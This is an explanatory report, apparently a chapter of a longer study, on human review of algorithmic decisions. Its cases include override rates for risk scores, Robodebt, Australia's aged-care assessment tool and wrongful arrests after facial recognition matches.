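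That figure dates from 2014, and Eticas' outside audit, *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), attributes it to a study by Zurita Bayona. Officials gave roughly the same figure ten years later, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Spain has since adopted a new protocol for assessing and managing risk, in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), so the rate may no longer describe current practice.

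The same investigation found that in 98 killings examined in a judicial review, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. A low rating can miss serious danger, but these figures do not show how many of the 55 ratings an attentive officer would have changed. The review covered only cases that ended in death, which are a tiny fraction of those VioGén assesses. Judging the officers would require knowing what they could have found out at the time.

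Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 judgment of Spain's National High Court about a woman who had reported her husband and asked the Civil Guard for a protection order. VioGén rated her risk as low. The officers made no further inquiries and lowered the rating one level, to "not appreciated", which counts statistically as an override. The court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her adequately.

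Figures for two other systems are less reliable. Agudo and colleagues repeated the 3.2% disagreement rate mentioned earlier for RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, but did not measure it. Accounts of Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people commonly state that staff changed fewer than one in a hundred of the computer's classifications. Both figures are secondhand and, although they point in the same direction as the Spanish one, they are too weak to support a conclusion about how the staff worked.

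### Why the rates differ

Part of the explanation is status. Judges are independent, answer to no line manager for individual rulings and have a long tradition of personal discretion, whereas police officers and employment clerks work under superiors who chose the tool and expect staff to use it.

The need to justify a departure probably matters too. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial services officers prepared the judges' reports and could recommend an override, but only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Judges, who needed no permission, overrode 18%. This gap is what we would expect if having to justify overrides discourages them, but the two jobs differ, so the comparison is not a clean test.

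Following a recommendation can also protect an official from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that when a released defendant commits a crime, a release that followed the recommendation is easier for the judge to defend than one that went against it.

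Stevenson and Doleac suspect something similar happened with Virginia's separate score for sex offenders. That score could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet sentences fell after it was introduced. A low score may have protected judges from political criticism for leniency they already thought right. The same incentive would encourage police officers to leave VioGén's rating unchanged.

Officials have a reason to disagree with a tool when they have information it did not use. The Colorado teams knew the new allegation and the Allegheny staff had heard the caller, but neither model used that information. In Spain, VioGén calculates its rating from an assessment the police carry out, so the rating may already reflect some of the officer's judgement. That would make officers more likely to agree with the rating even if they did not defer to it.

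The effect of workload is harder to assess. Experiments suggest that time pressure can increase reliance on a tool, but hurried judges in the bail studies often departed from its advice. Hearings in the mid-Atlantic city generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges had usually made up their minds beforehand. Utah judges held no hearing at all. Officials who are short of time may follow their own habits instead of the tool, and doing so is no more careful than rubber-stamping its advice.

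### What an override rate can prove

Agencies and their critics both cite override rates because overrides are easy to count. To interpret an override rate, it helps to know how often officials would have disagreed with the tool without seeing its advice.

| Decision-makers | Departed from the advice when they saw it | Disagreed with it when they did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge in Dane County | 24.5% | 30.1% |
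| Judges in Utah | about 52% | about 58% |
| Judges in the mid-Atlantic city | 18% | no figure |
| Spanish police using VioGén | about 5% | no figure |

The right-hand column shows that the score shifted the decisions of both the Utah judges and the Dane County judge by about six percentage points. The Utah judges overrode the tool more than twice as often (middle column) because they disagreed with it more to begin with, so their higher override rate does not mean they were far more independent of it.

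For the same reason, the Spanish figure does not prove rubber-stamping. Officers who accept VioGén's rating in 95% of cases might have chosen the same rating in 93% of cases working alone, which would mean the system hardly influences them. They might also have chosen it in only 60%, which would mean the system determines the rating in a large share of cases.

A high override rate does not prove diligence either. The strong and weak judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode at similar rates, and the Spanish officers who lowered a woman's rating had made no inquiries. The evidence of benefit is strongest in Colorado, where nobody could calculate an override rate because the tool gave a score without recommending a decision.

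An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers improve decisions can withhold the tool in a random share of cases, as the trials did. It can also check whether overrides turn out better than the advice they replaced, and whether they are concentrated in cases where the tool was wrong, as in Allegheny County. These checks take more work than counting, and they require a later outcome to compare decisions with. If the agency wrongly refuses a benefit, that outcome may never appear in its records unless the claimant appeals.

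### Judges and administrators

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on risk scores, and that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite frequent overrides, the lack of improvement in Dane County and the score's declining influence in Virginia. They think these findings should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias.

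That is a reasonable reading of the research on judges, but it does not contradict the Spanish record. The review covers pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions, overwhelmingly in the United States, and is not based on a systematic search of the literature. It does not cover police officers, prison staff or employment clerks, who lack many of the conditions that make it easy for a judge to disagree with a tool's recommendation.

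The conclusion is somewhat too reassuring even for judges, who often override the advice but may still rely on it too heavily when they follow it. Albright found that recommendations have an effect of their own, which suggests that some judges respond to more than the information in a score.

The administrative figures have the opposite weakness, since they show how often officers agree with the tool but not why. Spain could find out how much of the 95% agreement is deference by having officers record their own rating in a sample of cases before VioGén displays its result.

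## Discretion and the power to override in welfare decisions

American bail judges can depart from a risk score because the law makes the decision theirs. A welfare official has the same freedom only if a statute grants it and the agency's software and instructions do not restrict it. Three Australian programmes show how officials can lose this freedom. In the most recent, a tool sets home-care funding for older people, and the government and the Senate disagree about whether a trained assessor should be able to change its result.

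### The rule against surrendering discretion

If a statute provides that an official "may" cancel a payment, the official has to consider whether cancellation is right in the case at hand. Courts in common-law countries can set aside the decision if the official skipped that step, even if a careful official might have reached the same result. Australia's Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 prohibits two ways of skipping it: exercising a personal discretion "at the direction or behest of another person", and following "a rule or policy without regard to the merits of the particular case".

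Agencies may still have policies, and they need them to handle thousands of similar cases. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The British ministry refused an investment grant for the cylinders because its policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because a ministry can apply a firm policy as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

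Software that applies a policy to every case cannot take account of anything its designers did not provide for, so someone must be able to override the result. The courts have not settled whether an official must also exercise every discretion personally, according to guidance from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australia's federal agencies. The Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) repeats this guidance, which advises agencies to take independent legal advice before automating a discretion.

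The rule protects only discretion that the legislature has granted. A legislature can write a benefit scheme so that the statute fixes the result once certain facts exist, and the official then has no discretion to give up.

### Robodebt and the missing evidence

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, raised debts against people who had received benefits. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only an annual total. If that total did not match what a person had reported, and they did not supply better evidence, the software spread it evenly across the fortnights.

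Suppose a person earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed a benefit for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat the person as having hidden that amount each fortnight for six months and would calculate a debt, although every report was true.

Before Robodebt, compliance staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. No law allowed the agency to treat an average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the information behind one woman's debt could not support it.

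The scheme mainly took away officials' task of finding facts, which is different from choosing between lawful outcomes. Having a person approve each averaged debt would not have made the scheme lawful, because the debts would still have lacked evidence.

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and the agency reduced the outstanding debts to zero. The Federal Court approved a class-action settlement of A$112 million in 2021. According to the court, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from them. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

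A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023. It concluded, in a passage the Ombudsman quotes, that the automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". It also described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The commission counted the Ombudsman's own office among the checks that had failed to hinder the scheme, according to an extract in documents from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry.

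### A discretion that nobody coded

The Targeted Compliance Framework sets penalties for job seekers who miss appointments, job searches or other tasks required for income support. Those who persistently fail to meet these requirements lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then the payment itself, after which they have to wait four weeks and apply again. Until April 2022 the law stated that the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty if the job seeker had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that officials could waive the penalty when it was not an appropriate response. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

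The Australian Parliament introduced a discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payment, but nobody changed the software to allow for it. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, still decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. Once the official recorded that there was none, the system cancelled the payment immediately, giving nobody a chance to decide against cancellation. Australian social security law lets computer programs make decisions and treats them as decisions of the department's head. The Commonwealth Ombudsman nevertheless found the cancellations unlawful because neither the system nor the officials had exercised the new discretion.

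The failure affected 964 job seekers between April 2022 and July 2024, when the employment department paused these cancellations. Another 45 people lost payments automatically after the pause, under a different section of the Act. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives the first figure as 9,642, apparently because the Ombudsman's report prints a footnote number 2 directly after 964.

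The department told the Ombudsman that it had meant the amendment to reflect existing practice, so it had planned no changes to its processes. Its policy staff assumed that the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Quality checks at both agencies missed the error. The same 2022 Act required the department to establish a framework to protect job seekers who use digital services, covering natural justice and freedom from bias among other things, but the department had not done so more than three years later.

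A separate review by the consultancy Deloitte found in June 2025 that the system's logic did not match the framework's policy and legislative intent. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) reports that both agencies accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including keeping the cancellations on hold until the system complied with the law and training staff every year in exercising discretion.

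### The assessor who may not change the result

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for care that helps older people stay in their own homes. A trained assessor interviews the applicant and records the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool contains 11 clinically validated tests, such as tests of mobility and memory, which the assessor uses as needed. An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level.

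*Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law, describe three layers in the calculation. The algorithm identifies what the person can do, how well their present support meets their needs, and then any "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of others with similar needs. The result is one of the Support at Home levels, a place in a more basic home-support programme, or no ongoing help. A separate algorithm sets a priority category for Support at Home.

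Support at Home has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Placing someone one level too low or too high changes their funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

Formally, a person called the "assessment delegate" decides the level, approving services and classifying the applicant under powers in the Aged Care Act. But the department told assessors and delegates that from 1 November 2025 they had to accept the tool's result for all ongoing home support. They could depart from it only to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. Delegates can have an error in the assessment corrected within 42 days, but if they think a level 3 is clinically wrong, they cannot raise it to a level 4 on that basis.

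The mismatch between law and software was the reverse of the one in the job-seeker system, where the law gave officials a choice that the software did not offer. In this case the software still had an override function, which prompted the assessor for a reason, but the department held that the law gave no power to use it for ongoing home support. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts.

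The aged-care assessor, unlike the benefits official who handles 60 files an hour, has met the applicant and can gather the facts, but has no authority to change the outcome. The classification would probably count as solely automated under the European tests described earlier.

The delegate does not necessarily break the rule against surrendering discretion. The department relies on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets criteria for each level and, on the department's reading, permits no other result. If that is right, the delegate has no discretion to surrender, and the objection is to the rules themselves. However, the Act requires delegates to classify people by criteria, methods or procedures that the Rules prescribe, and an official noted in October 2025 that the Rules did not contain the regression equations for the compounding factors. An applicant could argue that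 part of the binding result rested on a formula with no clear legal basis.

### The case for removing override

*What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports evidence from a Senate hearing that the government decided to remove override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The government's main argument is that people with similar needs should receive similar funding, whoever assesses them. The money is also limited, so an assessor who is generous to one applicant may leave less for others. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of help.

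The department cites more than 22,000 assessments from a three-month trial in 2023 to justify its confidence in the algorithm. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data for the department, was far more cautious about what the data could support. It mainly considered whether they were fit for building a system that would operate alongside human funding assessments. The consultancy said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding, and did not examine whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

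Another weakness is how the designers set the levels. The strongest method would have been to follow people after assessment and see whether the care they received led to good outcomes. According to the article in Hindustan Times, there is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need, and experts can disagree on such estimates.

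### What reviews and complaints reveal

An applicant who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. In *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, Batt, an opposition MP, cites Senate hearing figures of 989 requests in the first five months of the new system, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the previous one. However, a new programme with different funding levels would probably have produced more disputes even if assessors had kept the power to override.

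Aged Care Guide, an information site, gives the outcomes of 541 requests for review. Applicants withdrew 215, and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, so they changed about 59% of the decisions they ruled on and about 24% of all those requested for review. Neither figure is an error rate for the tool, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a reason to complain. A reviewer who has to apply the same rules may also have changed a result because the assessor recorded the facts wrongly rather than because the algorithm misjudged them.

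Uniform rules are most clearly a problem for people with fast-moving diseases. MND Australia's *Response to Minister Rae’s comments on Aged Care assessment system* (2026) puts average life expectancy with motor neurone disease at 27 months from diagnosis. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. For someone with 27 months to live, that would be more than a third of the time left.

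### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his investigation of the tool on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers become results. The trials and consultations the department cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was to give people a route to review, plain-language explanations and access to the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

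Anderson also criticised the department for not verifying that every assessor held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him doubting that the department understood the legal framework it had created.

The most important of his report's ten recommendations is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also called for a full review of the assessment legislation and the rules behind the algorithm. Other proposals include stronger audits and clearer information about how to seek review (Social Mag, *Aide à domicile*, 2026).

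The investigation is strong evidence of poor administration, but it does not establish that the tool systematically underfunds people, because it did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or measure how often they were wrong. The department "noted" the recommendation on override. On 6 October it had published information about the funding algorithm, but Anderson considered it unclear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce the results.

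### Parliament's bill and the government's alternative

On 2 July 2026, the Senate had voted to restore override despite the Labor government's opposition. The Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 came from the Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that understated a person's needs or priority. It would also require clearer decision notices and allow backdated reassessments for people assessed since 1 November 2025. Labor controls the lower house, and assessors still had no power to replace the tool's results when the Ombudsman reported in October.

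Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers have a financial interest in higher funding levels, and the examples don't establish how common such errors are. Aged Care Insite reports that opponents of the bill argued it could undermine fairness and slow access. Delay would be a serious problem because about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

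The government's alternative is a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, said that a delegate would check the tool's result for "outliers", such as people with several interrelated conditions. The delegate could start a review, but the System Governor, who is the department's secretary, would decide whether to change the result. Anderson doubted that this would be enough.

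The Senate Community Affairs References Committee began its *Support at Home Program* inquiry on 4 November 2025, three days after the programme started. In November 2026 it issued an interim report with 19 recommendations. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that the committee urged the government to change the law immediately to permit human intervention at the point of assessment. Labor senators reserved their position, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027. The government has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, due in the first half of 2027.

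### Where courts locate the decision

When a delegate signs a result that only the software could determine, it is unclear who made the decision. Courts in Australia, Italy and Canada have approached that problem differently.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer negotiated over a tax debt. An official entered details into a template, and the tax office's computer produced a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum covering both the tax and the interest. The taxpayer paid it, but the office later told him that he still owed interest. Two of the three judges in Australia's Full Federal Court held that the office had never decided to waive the interest. They reasoned that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it, and the official had not concluded that the interest should be waived. The third judge, Duncan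 Kerr, replied that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to technology, because decisions can now occur without human mental input.

The majority's test can hurt the people human involvement is meant to protect. The taxpayer could not rely on an official letter, and someone harmed by a wholly automated result might have no decision to challenge. Statutes can avoid this problem by treating a program's output as an official's decision, as Australian social security law does. The test would do little for aged-care applicants, because a delegate who accepts the tool's level does reach a conclusion, even though the delegate could not have reached any other.

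Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, requires a larger human role. Teachers brought a series of cases after a ministry algorithm assigned them to posts, sometimes far from home and regardless of their preferences. In April 2019 the court held that agencies must exercise discretion themselves when designing the tool, rather than leave it to the software. In December 2019 it allowed agencies to use algorithms even for discretionary decisions, but not as the sole basis for them. Drawing on Article 22 of the GDPR, it required that a person be able to check, confirm or refute the automated result. The Australian arrangement would fail this test because the assessor can check the answers entered into the tool but cannot refute its result.

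In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a visa officer refused an Iranian applicant a work permit to start a lift and escalator business. The applicant objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, a tool that helps officers process applications. The Federal Court found that the officer, not the software, had made the decision. It then considered only whether the decision was reasonable on the record, and held that the use of artificial intelligence was irrelevant to that question.

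Under the Canadian approach, courts do not have to establish what an officer was thinking. But an officer can accept a recommendation without thought and still write a refusal that looks reasonable, and the record may not show what the software left out. A delegate who correctly applied binding aged-care rules would probably also pass this test. The Italian approach is the only one of the three under which a court considers whether the human decision-maker could have reached a different result. An Australian court could not use that approach to set aside a clear statute, so the power to override an aged-care result has to come from Parliament.

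### Consistency and judgement

The government's concern about consistency is reasonable, because officials with wide discretion have often used it badly, as some Dutch student-grant officers and most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did. Nobody has published a comparable test of aged-care assessors. The department also failed to verify the assessors' qualifications, which weakens the case for trusting their overrides.

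The tool's dependence on what assessors enter also weakens the case for trusting it. Assessors choose which clinical tests to use and how to record a hesitant answer, so two of them may describe the same person differently, and the difference will affect the funding the algorithm calculates. An assessor who expects a wrong result may also adjust the answers to avoid it, as staff in highly automated Dutch agencies did. This works like an override but leaves no stated reason for anyone to check.

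Equal treatment also depends on whether the tool accounts for the differences that matter. Two people may need the same help today even though one has a stable condition and the other will soon be unable to walk. The government has made a special arrangement for people with motor neurone disease, which suggests it accepts that the problem exists for at least one group.

The department could limit assessors' discretion to override by requiring written reasons, having a second clinician check a sample, and publishing override rates for each assessment organisation. If many assessors gave the same reason for overriding, the department would know which rule to examine. It could also have two assessors see some applicants independently, to find out how much of the inconsistency arises before the algorithm runs. These checks would take staff time, which matters when so many people are waiting.

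The Senate's bill would let assessors correct results only upwards. Within a limited budget, this could lengthen the wait for others, and it would leave overfunding uncorrected. But underfunding does more harm than overfunding, which wastes money, because it can leave someone unable to live safely at home. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool among the programme settings that too often accelerate older people's decline.

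## Police decisions based on matches, alerts and risk scores

The Australian aged-care assessor cannot change the software's result, even if they think it is wrong. Police officers are usually free to ignore a computer's output, but the law also lets them stop, search or arrest someone on suspicion, before any court has heard that person. If a mistake leads to three months in jail, it cannot be reversed the way an agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped.

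At that point, the law protects people by requiring a certain level of suspicion. In the United States, an officer who stops someone briefly needs *reasonable suspicion*, meaning specific facts that point to a crime. An arrest requires *probable cause*, a stronger factual basis for believing that this person committed a crime. European countries have comparable thresholds. Whether police can meet these thresholds with the help of a face match, an alert about an air passenger or a computer's prediction depends largely on what else they know.

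### From a photograph to an arrest

A face search begins with a *probe image*, usually a still from a security camera. Software converts the face into a template, a set of numbers describing it, and compares this with the template of every photo in a database, such as a police collection of mug shots. Each comparison yields a similarity score. The system lists the photos that score above a threshold, or the highest-scoring ones. An examiner compares these candidates with the probe image and may pass one to a detective as a lead. The detective should then corroborate the lead with other evidence connecting the person to the crime before asking a judge for an arrest warrant.

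The similarity score measures how closely two photos match, not how likely the candidate is to have committed the crime. Suppose the software, at the chosen threshold, wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of different people. A search of 250,000 mug shots, roughly the size of the database that St Louis police use, would then return 2.5 innocent candidates on average. If the database contains the culprit and the software finds him or her, about two in seven candidates are right. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, whatever the score. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) quotes the same point from a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, whom police arrested after a "93%" match.

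The examiner is a weak check on such errors. The software has already picked out the people who look most like the culprit, and people are poor at telling similar strangers apart. The examiner also has only the two pictures the software compared. In the Swiss experiment described earlier, reviewers who had the same facts as the model could not spot its largest errors.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that facial recognition software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photos. But nobody has independently tested its accuracy in ordinary police use, with blurry stills and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches. In federal tests in 2019, some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men.

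### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested the wrong man, Robert Williams, for stealing watches from an expensive shop in 2018. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, had picked him out of hundreds of photos that the state's software returned. According to The Washington Post, she later testified that she had "loved" the growth pattern of his facial hair and the thickness of his lips. She had studied the face closely rather than rubber-stamping the software's results.

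No one caught her mistake in the next steps. A security contractor who had seen only the footage of the theft chose Williams from a photo line-up, and a magistrate approved the arrest. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on Williams's behalf. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* summarises the claim that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application. It adds that Detroit then had no policy on face recognition and had not trained its officers in the technology's dangers.

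Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and accepting rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. According to ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face search, or because of a search followed directly by a photo line-up. They may hold a line-up only if independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime. The city must also train its officers and audit cases going back to February 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant (Acker and O'Hara, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, 2023). Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports a further duty to tell defence lawyers when police used the technology as evidence.

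The restriction on line-ups is the least obvious of these rules and perhaps the most useful. A line-up normally tests a detective's suspicion against a witness's memory, but after a face search it mostly repeats the software's comparison. The software has found someone who resembles the culprit. Police then fill the other places with people who resemble that candidate, not the culprit, as the ACLU explains in a passage quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). An innocent candidate is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up.

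Detroit had already tightened its rules after Williams's arrest. The department told Michigan Public that it had introduced a policy with three independent sign-offs, but these add little if everyone who signs relies on the same resemblance. Metro Times reports that the newer rules treated a match only as a tip, but that wrongful arrests still happened under them. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 after another false match.

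Woodruff sued the detective. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled for the detective without a trial (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). A person arrested by mistake may therefore get no compensation from the officer responsible.

### Arrests without other evidence

The Washington Post found 23 police departments whose records were detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated their matches. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. These departments are not a random sample, so the finding does not show how common the practice is nationally.

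One of the cases came from St Louis, where detectives ran a facial recognition search on a blurry still of an attacker in a hood and surgical mask. They put one of the candidates, Christopher Gatlin, in a line-up and showed it to the victim, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. The victim first pointed to another man, and a detective steered him towards Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Prosecutors dropped the charges after a judge excluded the identification. When questioned by Gatlin's lawyer, the lead detective said this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

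Reports and lawsuits from 2026 describe similar failures. In Dillon's case, an officer photographed a security screen with his phone, and an investigator used the grainy pictures for a facial recognition search. Dillon lived 300 miles from the restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child away, and a manager there had described the man as a regular customer. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), police also checked number-plate readers, which had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the area. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application left out the number-plate result and the image's poor quality.

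Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in custody over a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida, after an "85 percent" match. His time cards showed he had been at work in North Carolina. The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor, but Reason identifies only one other investigative step, a photo line-up.

By September 2026 Clare Garvie, a researcher at the Policing Project, knew of at least 16 wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this number, because most police departments do not have to report how often they search, and many mistakes may never come to light. The technology has also helped police solve difficult cases. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used it alongside phone locations and social media posts, and their investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

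Two neighbouring police departments in North Dakota reportedly treated the same facial recognition match differently. West Fargo police ran the photo from a fraudster's fake identity card through the software, which matched it to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. According to her lawsuit, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, West Fargo declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. Detectives in Fargo obtained a warrant. They had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run the bank's surveillance photos through the system, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Lipps spent nearly six months in custody, although part of that time was also for unrelated probation violations. If her account is right, the software's error led to a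 wrongful arrest only because Fargo's detectives skipped a check that West Fargo police had thought necessary.

Police had time in these cases to ask an employer or a bank where the person had been. They arrested Gatlin eight months after the assault, Dillon nine months after the incident at the restaurant, and Williams more than a year after the theft. In most of the known cases, police had also received a warning that a match is not proof, according to ACLU of Maryland. Warnings also had little effect in the experiments described earlier.

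### The Kentucky ruling

The Post's investigation included the police department in Florence, Kentucky, whose records showed four arrests without corroboration. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use their judgement. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue a lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, one of the department's detectives.

Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes the case in detail. A bank camera clearly recorded the face of a man trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Kilmer ran the image through face recognition software and accepted a match with Osorio's mug shot. He then told the court that he had found the photo using "investigative tools" and that the two men matched. Osorio lived in Nebraska and had been at work there. He spent about two weeks in custody in January 2025.

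Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches and seizures, forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes him. American officials are generally immune from such lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer argued that no earlier case had prohibited relying on face recognition alone. Meredith replied that any reasonable officer would have known better, and compared trusting the software without question to trusting a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. The department's policy also counted against Kilmer because it had warned him that a match was only a lead.

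At this stage the judge had to assume that Osorio's account was true, so Kilmer may still obtain immunity if the evidence contradicts it. A district judge's ruling also does not bind other courts.

The case shows that a warrant can fail as a safeguard because the judge, though independent of the police and acting before the arrest, cannot question a face match that the application does not mention. The Daily Record (2026) quotes a lawyer from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, who describes such applications as burying the unreliable step in the investigation. In early 2025, according to the Post, only seven states had laws that explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose their use of face recognition. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

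### Live cameras and the "human failsafe"

Live face recognition gives officers only moments to respond, while a search for an unknown thief can take weeks. South Wales Police used it on about 50 occasions between 2017 and 2019, scanning crowds for people on a watchlist of 400 to 800 names. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) estimates that the cameras may have scanned around 500,000 faces. The software deleted the image if it found no match. If it found a match, no one could approach the person until two people, including at least one police officer, had decided to act.

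Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on the watchlist, challenged the scheme. One of his arguments concerned British public bodies' duty to consider how their policies affect equality. The lower court had rejected this argument, partly because a person always checked the match.

The Court of Appeal disagreed in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020). It held that this "human failsafe" did not satisfy the duty, which concerns how an authority prepares a policy and not whether individual decisions turn out right. The judges added that people also misidentify faces, which is why criminal courts warn juries about identification evidence. The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not disclose the details needed to test it, but the court held that the force could not pass its duty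 to someone else.

The court noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. Its reasoning is still persuasive, because officers who check alerts one at a time, like officials who review single benefit files, can easily miss a pattern of bias.

Bridges also won because the police had too much discretion. No clear rules determined where they could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law". But the court accepted that the two deployments near Bridges were proportionate, since the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. The judgment therefore did not rule out live face recognition under clearer rules.

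### Five false hits in six

The EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send passengers' booking details to a national passenger information unit. Software compares the details with police databases and with predetermined criteria, such as travel patterns that police associate with drug smuggling. Staff must review each match individually before passing it to the authorities that can question or arrest the traveller.

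In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case brought by a Belgian human rights group, the Court of Justice of the European Union cited European Commission figures on the automated checks. Individual review showed that at least five out of six people identified by the checks in 2018 and 2019 had been wrongly flagged. At most about 17% of the hits were therefore correct, close to the 14% in the earlier benefit fraud example.

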